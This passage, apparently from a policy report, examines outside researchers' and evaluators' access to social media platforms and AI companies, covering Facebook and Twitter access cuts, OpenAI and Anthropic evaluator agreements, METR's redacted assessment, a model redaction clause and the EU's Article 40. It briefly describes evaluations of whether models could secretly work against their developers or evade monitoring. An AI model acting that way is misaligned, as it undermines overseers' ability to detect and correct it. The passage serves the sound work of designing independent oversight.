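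Suppose 4% of posts in the usual algorithmic feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 5% in a chronological feed. An experiment that moved users to the chronological feed would then increase their exposure to these sources by a quarter. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share to 3% but don't change the chronological feed, the same experiment would find an increase of two-thirds. Readers may conclude that the algorithm strongly protects people from misinformation, when much of that protection was temporary.

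The researchers acknowledged in their reply that the changes could have affected their results, Heiss and Freiling report. The comparison remains valid for the algorithm that Facebook was running in those months. The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding that users' attitudes did not change, but it applies to both. The emergency measures may have removed some polarising posts that would normally have made the algorithm's users angrier, and the experiment could not detect the effect of posts that nobody saw.

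Facebook made the changes to prevent unrest after a disputed election, and there is no need to suppose it meant to influence the research. Few people would have wanted it to wait until an experiment ended. The design was at fault because it let Facebook change the platform during the study without giving the academics a complete record of the changes to use in their analysis.

### When companies withdraw access

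Researchers who used ordinary tools did not have to negotiate with anyone, but their access was no more secure. In January 2021, Twitter started letting approved academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free through its API. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the following February it gave a week's notice that it would end free access. It postponed the change until the spring, then offered a basic package of 10,000 tweets a month for $100. At that rate, collecting what an academic used to get in one month would take 83 years and cost $100,000. Packages for large organisations reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

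The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers that September. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show the proportion of all projects affected.

*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt et al., 2024) counted 27,453 studies based on Twitter data since 2006. The number published each year rose until 2023, when it fell by 13%. Many of the studies published that year must have used data collected earlier, so the full effect of losing the API was probably larger and came later. Interest in the platform may also have declined for other reasons.

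CrowdTangle, which Facebook had owned since 2016, let researchers and journalists see which public posts were attracting the most attention. In 2021, a journalist's daily lists of the most popular links, often from right-wing commentators, embarrassed Facebook's executives. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team that year, stopped accepting new users in early 2022 and closed the tool in August 2024, 12 weeks before a US presidential election. The company replaced it with the more restrictive Meta Content Library.

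The closure also made Meta's other data harder to check. Allen and colleagues had used CrowdTangle's share counts as one of their tests of the URLs dataset.

New York University's Ad Observatory tried to avoid depending on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and the explanation of why they had been targeted. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the team's accounts. It said that the extension broke its rules against automated collection and that Facebook's settlement with the FTC required it to act. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

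The volunteers could still collect advertisements, but the team lost access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's official advertising archive, which it had also relied on. Laura Edelson, one of the team's leaders, said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting data through the project also lost access. Even independently collected data are of limited use if researchers need the company's tools to interpret them.

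None of these researchers had a contract that obliged the company to let them finish. Twitter changed its prices, Meta closed a product and Facebook enforced its terms of service, all of which companies do routinely. People who study AI models through an ordinary API account have no such contract either, and OpenAI is already withdrawing self-service fine-tuning from researchers who relied on it.

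### Warning signs to check before launch

A designer can test for the first weakness by asking which projects could finish if the company cancelled the programme tomorrow. If none could, the programme gives researchers no right to continue. The contract should let the company stop accepting new projects at any time but oblige it to support those already under way. In the invented laboratory, that means at least 12 weeks of access, plus time for output checks and for another team to repeat the main experiment. The company could suspend a team after a security breach, but an outside body should confirm the reason within days.

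The second warning sign is that every number comes from the company and nobody can compare it with another source. The company should publish basic totals, such as how many conversations a dataset contains and what share it removed. Researchers with a special version of a model can also test it themselves, for example by sending the same 500 harmless but borderline prompts to that version and to the public product. If one refuses 50 and the other 150, the company needs to explain the difference. This test would not reveal every substitution, but it costs very little.

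A programme that depends on one company official is also fragile, because officials leave and companies are sold. Twitter's academic access lasted little more than two years and ended under a new owner. Even strong support from a chief executive may not be enough. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told Congress about the plan for Social Science One, yet King and Persily spent much of the following 20 months trying to get different parts of his company to agree. An enthusiastic head of research cannot promise another department's engineers, so a designer should ask whether the legal, security and engineering departments have each approved the programme in writing, and whether it has its own staff and a budget for several years.

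The last thing to check is whether the company can change the system during a study without telling the researchers. An AI company will sometimes need to make changes mid-study, for instance to block a new method of misuse. It can apply the fix to the public product and leave the preserved research version alone. If researchers have to study the live product, the company should give them a dated log of every change that could affect the results, including temporary ones.

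Researchers should also be able to detect changes that the log omits. A team could send the same 200 prompts every morning throughout the study. If the model normally refuses about 20 of them and one day refuses 60, something has almost certainly changed, and the team can analyse the results before and after that date separately. Guess and colleagues' experiment had no such fixed comparison, because its control group used the same algorithm that Facebook was changing.

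## Writing the terms on publication, redaction and payment

Evaluators who test unreleased AI models normally sign a contract, unlike most of the social media researchers who lost access. Besides access, the contract determines what the evaluators may publish, what the company may remove from their report and who pays.

### The terms OpenAI published in 2025

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). Evaluators could use their work in non-commercial research, but they had to submit anything they wanted to publish for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy. The excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI to respond, no list of acceptable reasons for refusing and no way to appeal.

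The definition of confidential information is very broad, covering OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce and any work an evaluator creates with them. If a team finds that an unreleased model can break into a bank's network, the team's own transcripts and scores are OpenAI's confidential information. If OpenAI releases the model, the team has a better claim to publish results from the public version. Results from a helpful-only version, which lacks refusal training, show most clearly what the model can do, but they would stay confidential because OpenAI never releases that version.

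The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an evaluator whose draft OpenAI rejected could not have shown readers the clause that allowed the rejection. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, but outsiders can't tell whether it has rejected others.

In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but trade secrets stay protected while they remain trade secrets. An expiry date is a good idea, but two years is twice the model's working life in the invented laboratory's timetable.

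Other terms are worth copying. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Where necessary, it also agrees not to store evaluators' queries, which makes it harder for anyone to train the next model on their tests. When outsiders reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst possible uses of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, the company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. An access agreement could require a similar response to every report.

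### Embedded evaluators in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made the same pledge, according to Mowshowitz. Both companies also promised to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment and workspace. According to a Ukrainian-language article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом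 на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model design.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on November 16. The table compares the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
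|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Two assessments planned; team size unclear | Six weeks; team size unclear | Unclear |
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run, then test monitoring | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Find and fix problems in training by studying models' internals |
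| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, transcripts | Models' internals |
| Pay | None, but free tokens | Unclear; OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer it | None; METR accepts access and tokens | As for Apollo | As for Apollo |
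| Redaction | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside the company | Unclear |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others make contact | Staff responsible for the work | Staff responsible for the work | Staff responsible for the work |
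| Who sees the full report | METR and Anthropic | Apollo and OpenAI | METR and OpenAI | Transluce and OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's project differs from the others because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. Contract work can be useful, but a company shouldn't count it as an independent check.

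### Scope and choice of questions

An access agreement must first state what the evaluators will investigate. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Any of these claims could be false, so the project has a real chance of producing bad news. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess.

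METR's first project at OpenAI divides the choice of what to study differently. The project covers one training run, OpenAI's largest yet to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and METR decides what to look for in that run and which experiments to try. This gives evaluators useful freedom, provided that the run is the one that matters most.

Amodei's pledge also described checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents, and fixed projects suit that task poorly. Someone who spends six weeks reviewing alignment tests is unlikely to notice a broken promise in another department. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of organisations but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI said it would give assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. It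 presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, which is a fair reason to start small, but it didn't explain how a set of temporary projects amounts to the access an employee has. The pilot seems reasonable as a research programme, but it is a poor substitute for continuing oversight.

A contract could reserve a fifth of the evaluators' time for questions they choose after they arrive. In a six-week project, that is six working days, enough to follow up something unexpected in the records. The evaluators should also keep a list of refused requests. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and readers need to know about refusals to judge what an evaluator might have missed.

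### Approving people and talking to staff

OpenAI approves the individuals on Transluce's team. A company has good reasons to screen people who will see its secrets, as some may be about to join a competitor, but an unrestricted right of approval would let it quietly exclude its most effective critics. The agreement should limit rejections to listed grounds, such as a failed security check or a current job with a rival, and require the company to give its reason in writing. The evaluators could then appeal or name a replacement.

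Interviews need separate rules because the most useful information may not be in any document. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is much more cautious because of its rule on confirming what employees say.

The terms can reasonably require evaluators to confirm employees' statements with the company, since an employee may be mistaken. The company could have five working days to confirm or correct a statement, and evaluators could say publicly if it did neither. Evaluators should also be able to use anything they hear as a lead. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, they can ask for that weekend's logs without quoting the engineer.

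Employees also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over alleged disclosures to METR, and the dismissals are disputed. An agreement between a company and an evaluator doesn't necessarily change what an employee's own contract allows. The company should therefore give staff written permission to speak to the evaluators, list the few subjects they must not discuss, and promise not to punish anyone who makes an honest mistake about the limits. Without that permission, cautious employees will probably say nothing, and the evaluators won't know what they have missed.

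### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the company's safety work may fall behind.

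The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can be helping to build its successor long before the public hears of the first model. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

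Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in speed.

The main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

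The published benchmark results alone therefore can't establish a doubling. METR also relied on its interviews and internal evidence, where the redactions mattered.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

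This right was broader than the categories announced in October. METR began the assessment two months before that announcement, so the two sides may have agreed on its terms earlier.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report under still stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, which contained much less worth hiding than the records METR examined for the November assessment. A company that shows evaluators more will usually have more to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of openness unless readers also know how much the evaluators saw.

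### What readers lost and what they still learned

The assessment was useful despite the redactions. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait weeks for a training run, so overall progress may not speed up as much as the employee's own work. A reader who had seen only the staff estimate would have greatly overestimated how much the model sped up progress.

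METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was correct for that indicator but gave a misleading impression, and Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

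METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So the broad redaction right did not stop METR from publishing a different conclusion from Anthropic's.

Readers could not check that conclusion, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that such reliance is especially harmful while researchers lack settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant's verdict is informative without the underlying invoices because accountants follow established rules, but for AI risk, other researchers need the evidence to develop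 such rules. METR's case fits this argument well, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic also had a serious reason for secrecy. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other laboratories could learn from the redacted details how to go faster. That would be counterproductive for a report about the dangers of rapid progress.

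It isn't obvious which evidence would have been bad for Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive urged the industry to slow down. Investors might welcome signs of rapid progress that would alarm a regulator, so readers can't correct for the company's bias by assuming it always hides evidence of rapid progress.

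### Letting more people read the full report

A company can withhold evidence from the public and still show it to a few more people. A second evaluator could read the material Anthropic removed and state whether it supports METR's conclusion. This would take far less work than repeating an 11-week assessment. It would test METR's judgement, though not the accuracy of Anthropic's records.

A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full report. An agreement should settle in advance how the parties will handle such a request. One of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts lets evaluators disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Evaluators would still need the company's consent to meet a request that has no legal force. The contract could instead let a few elected representatives or their technical advisers read the report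 in a closed room, under the same duty of secrecy as the evaluators.

Government institutes that test AI models are also suitable readers, since some of their staff already handle companies' secrets. If the agreement names the readers before the work starts, the company can't choose only friendly ones after seeing the findings.

### Review before publication

A company should see a draft before publication because evaluators make mistakes and may not recognise every secret. But this review can become a negotiation over the conclusions, so AI evaluators need the final say on the text, as the lead academics had in the 2020 election studies.

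METR (2026) showed a good way to handle corrections in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February. METR found that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since. It then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended that people read the original. Readers could therefore see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

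Evaluators can also review the company's own redactions. METR (2026) received the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Reviewing redactions takes little extra time once evaluators have read the full text, and it gives the company a reason not to cut more than it needs to.

An evaluator should always be free to describe the limits of its work. METR's statements about redaction do this in a sentence or two. Its October review stated that Anthropic had removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment disclosed that most of the best evidence was missing. Without these statements, a reader could not tell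 which of the three documents, all with confident conclusions, had published its evidence.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

The simplest conflict of interest arises when a company pays the organisation that assesses it. OpenAI's promise not to link payment to results prevents an open bribe, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. Suppose one AI company provides $6 million of an evaluator's $10 million annual budget. A harsh report could end that relationship and force the evaluator to cut more than half its staff, even if the company had paid the full fee for the report.

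METR avoids most of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment from AI companies. It does accept free tokens, which it says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. During the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis. The assessed company can reasonably provide free computing for an assessment, but the evaluator becomes dependent on the company if it also needs that computing for unrelated research.

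Other conflicts of interest don't involve payment. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. SE Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their authority from the state, and a bank can't remove them.

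METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against the strongest version of this criticism, but they don't show whether METR would publish a damaging finding if doing so meant losing all future access. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people have worked or studied together, so a rule against every social tie would probably exclude most of them. A more practical rule would exclude people who have close personal relationships at the company, own shares in it or have a pending job application there, and would make the remaining connections public.

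The company should also declare its interest in the evaluator. Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI that would have valued it at more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but a similar offer during an assessment would give the evaluators a strong reason to please OpenAI. The agreement could forbid takeover and job offers until a year after publication.

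In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, introduced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. The main advantage of a common minimum is that it makes it harder for a company to replace an evaluator who refuses poor terms with one who accepts them. The standard works only if most respected evaluators follow it, and it cannot force a company to invite any of them.

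Pooled funding would address payment more directly. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them a fixed rate. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared factories that hired their own auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developers.

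The invented laboratory could start such a fund alone. If a team's salaries and expenses for a 12-week place come to $150,000, the 20 places cost $3 million a year. The laboratory could give three years' money, $9 million, to the outside body that appoints its review panel. It could then not cut the budget after an embarrassing report. A fund shared by several companies would be stronger, because an evaluator who lost one company's goodwill could still find work with the others.

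Public money would remove the companies' influence over the budget, but it brings political pressure and may disappear after an election. Donors also have opinions about AI. A mixture of sources is probably safest, as long as the evaluator could survive losing any one of them. Independent money does not guarantee access. Foundations paid for Social Science One's research, and Facebook still took 20 months to deliver data that the organisers had expected in two.

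### A redaction clause

The redaction clause is the hardest to write because the company does know some things that it should keep secret. But a company can misuse the right to redact without lying. Suppose a report rests on 20 pieces of evidence, ten that support the company's safety claim and ten that count against it. If the company removes three of the first ten and nine of the second, readers see seven favourable pieces and one unfavourable one. Each redaction might be defensible, but together they make evenly split evidence look strongly favourable.

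The evaluator can correct this by publishing the tally. It can also often replace a secret with a less precise version. If the computing power used for training grew 3.7 times in a year, publishing "between two and five times" may give readers what they need without revealing the exact figure to competitors.

The following wording combines these remedies with the better terms from the 2026 agreements. The deadlines and the 12-month limit are suggestions.

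1. The evaluator alone decides its conclusions and how confident it is in them. The company may not block publication of the report. It may only remove details under this clause.
2. The company may remove personal data, legally privileged material, details that would help someone break into its systems or cause serious physical harm, and technical details that would help a competitor build or improve a model. The parties will attach examples of each before work starts.
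3. The company may not remove information because it is unfavourable or embarrassing. If the company has published the same kind of information when it was favourable, it may not call it secret here.
4. The company must remove as little as possible. Where a range, a rounded number or a general description would protect the secret, the evaluator will use that instead.
5. The company must give the evaluator a written reason for each removal. The report will show where the removal is and which category it falls under.
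6. The evaluator may state how important the removed evidence was, whether it supported or weakened the company's claims, and whether the removal was justified. It must not reveal the secret in doing so.
7. The company has ten working days to request removals. If the parties disagree, or the company misses the deadline, an independent reviewer named in this agreement will read the full report and decide within five working days. The disputed details stay out until then.
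8. The reviewer and the public bodies named in this agreement will receive the full report and keep its secrets. If the evaluator finds an urgent danger, it may tell those bodies immediately.
9. Each removal expires after 12 months unless the reviewer finds that publication would still cause serious harm.
10. The evaluator may always publish this agreement, the sources of its funding, and a list of what it asked for and did not receive.

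With these deadlines, a disagreement adds at most three weeks. A team in the invented laboratory with a draft ready in week 31 could publish in week 34, when the model would still have 18 weeks of service left.

Rule 6 will sometimes conflict with rule 2. If the evaluator reveals that a removed fact weakens the theory that faster progress came from more computing power, a competitor may guess what the fact was. To reduce this risk, the reviewer could combine several removals into one statement, such as "four of the six removed items weakened the company's claim".

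The clause would not have made all of METR's evidence public, because much of what Anthropic removed would probably count as technical detail that could help a competitor. But readers would have learned whether the missing evidence pointed towards faster or slower progress, and a reviewer from outside METR and Anthropic would have read it. The reviewer would need to understand AI research well enough to recognise a real trade secret and have no stake in any AI company. Few people meet both conditions, so the parties should agree on a reviewer before the evaluators start work, when neither side knows whom the findings will favour.

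## Moving the gatekeeper outside the company

A fair contract helps only the evaluators a company lets in. In nearly all the AI and social media programmes described so far, the company could turn a researcher away and nobody could overrule it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, is the most complete attempt to take that decision away from the company. Its Article 40 lets public regulators decide who may study a platform's internal data, and requires the platform to give those researchers access.

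The strictest parts of the law cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, counted 28 such services after the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web. The three new services must comply by January 2027, so rules written with social media and shopping sites in mind will soon apply to a frontier AI company.

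### Public data and internal data

Article 40 contains two rights. The lighter one, in paragraph 12, covers data that anyone can see, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the platform itself. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep personal data safe and request only the data they need to study a "systemic risk" in the EU. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Both universities and non-profit groups can qualify.

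Platforms still decide who gets access to public data, although the Commission can punish them for refusing improperly. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* reports that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

The stronger right, in paragraph 4, covers data that the platform does not make public. Only vetted researchers can use it, meaning those whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project. Each EU country has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers could start using this right on October 29, 2025, when a delegated act (detailed rules that the Commission issues under a law) came into force.

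### From application to data

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a video platform recommends extreme diets to teenagers. It would ask for the recommendations shown to teenage accounts over six months and explain why it can't answer the question with public posts. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the request. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team can apply to that coordinator directly or through the one in its own country, which gives an opinion.

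Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven things that each researcher must show:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They have disclosed who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. They need the data, for the period requested, to answer their question.
6. The research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge the measures against them.
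7. They will publish the results free of charge.

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must comply with. The request specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the method of access, which may be a secure enclave. The coordinator also publishes a summary so other researchers can see what it has approved.

A platform can object only if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request. Commercial interests alone do not justify refusal, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), though they can justify tighter conditions. If the coordinator rejects the objection, the platform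 can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform objects | 15 days |
| Coordinator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The parties choose a mediator and start | 20 working days |
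| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

A platform that used every step could delay access until about 33 weeks after the application, even if the coordinator met its deadline. In the invented laboratory's timetable, a team that applied on the day a model came out would finish its 12-week project in week 45 of the model's 52-week life. That would leave another team only seven weeks to repeat the work. If there were no objection, access could begin after about 16 weeks, still much longer than the laboratory's six weeks.

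Platforms also have more ways to challenge a decision than researchers do. The delegated act offers mediation to platforms but not to rejected applicants, who can reapply or go to court under national law.

Several rules fix faults that damaged earlier programmes. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data, so researchers don't have to guess what exists. They must supply codebooks and logs of changes, which would have helped the academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 election. They may not restrict standard analysis tools unless the coordinator's request includes that restriction. The delegated act also confirms that sharing the requested personal data is a legal obligation under EU privacy law, so under these rules Facebook could not have used that law in the same way to delay Social Science One.

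### The first year

Before the rules took effect, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they planned a total of 602 applications in the first 12 months, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, almost seven months after the rules took effect.

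None had led to approval by mid-September, according to notes on a conference speech by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), however, wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, made in the first week. Even if that request succeeded, the procedure has produced very little research so far.

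*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a refused team's account of what went wrong. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok may have boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's existing research tool failed to deliver, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened, and were refused on February 19.

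The researchers failed five of the seven criteria. They did not prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They also said too little about their commercial independence, their security measures, their need for the data, and how they would publish without exposing personal information. Two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

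Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application. A successful team would probably need its university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They had also assumed that Dutch law would govern their request because they had submitted it in the Netherlands, but the Dutch coordinator's opinion was not binding and the decision fell under Irish law. The language mistake would have been easy to fix if someone had pointed it out in the first week instead of after 80 working days. A quick check for missing documents seems worth copying into any AI programme.

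### Fines and slow compliance

The coordinators approve researchers, but the Commission enforces the platforms' duty to give access. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Its enforcement of Article 40 has so far concerned public data, because platforms have received few or no approved requests for internal data.

X, formerly Twitter, received the first fine in December 2025, when the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this and gave it six months to do so, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers will have waited about three years by X's deadline,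 longer than most frontier models stay in service.

In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome and left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A company can reply to preliminary findings or offer changes before the Commission makes a decision. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, settled its case by making binding commitments.

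Article 40 is backed by the threat of a fine, which Social Science One lacked. But a fine punishes the company after the researchers have lost their time. For AI models, a regulator would also need the power to order temporary access during the dispute, or at least to make the company preserve the model until it ends.

### Objections to Article 40

Platforms objected that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. That makes the platforms inconsistent, but it doesn't make anyone's records safer. The safeguards answer the objection better. A coordinator can keep the data inside a secure enclave that logs every user, and it can end a project's access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions, as the law firm Matheson points out.

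Trade secrets are harder to judge, because a coordinator has to weigh how likely and serious the harm would be and whether the conditions of access would prevent it. This test seems suitable for AI companies too. It would often favour them, since leaked weights can't be recalled, but it would rarely justify refusing to let researchers run tests on the company's own servers.

The process places a heavy burden on applicants and regulators. If each application took researchers and university staff 150 hours, the first 49 would have taken 7,350 hours. Ireland does most of the regulators' work because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in 2025. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) criticises the vetting as complex and slow. Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, thought the pace too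 slow given the urgency of the risks, especially in an election year.

Goanta and Iamnitchi defend the heavy burden of proof, even though their own request was refused, because the data can reveal Europe's most serious vulnerabilities. Their case is strong for individuals' viewing histories but weaker for average results from a test of a new feature, which may contain no personal data. A lighter procedure for such results would let the regulators concentrate on dangerous requests.

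The rules also prevent most journalists and independent researchers from becoming vetted researchers, because they don't belong to a research organisation. Academics outside the EU may apply, but only to study risks inside it, so a Kenyan university could use Article 40 to study a platform's effects on German voters but not on Kenyan ones. Anyone comparing several platforms must apply separately for each. Non-profits can use the right to public data, but that right doesn't cover a platform's internal data.

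### How far Article 40 reaches into ChatGPT

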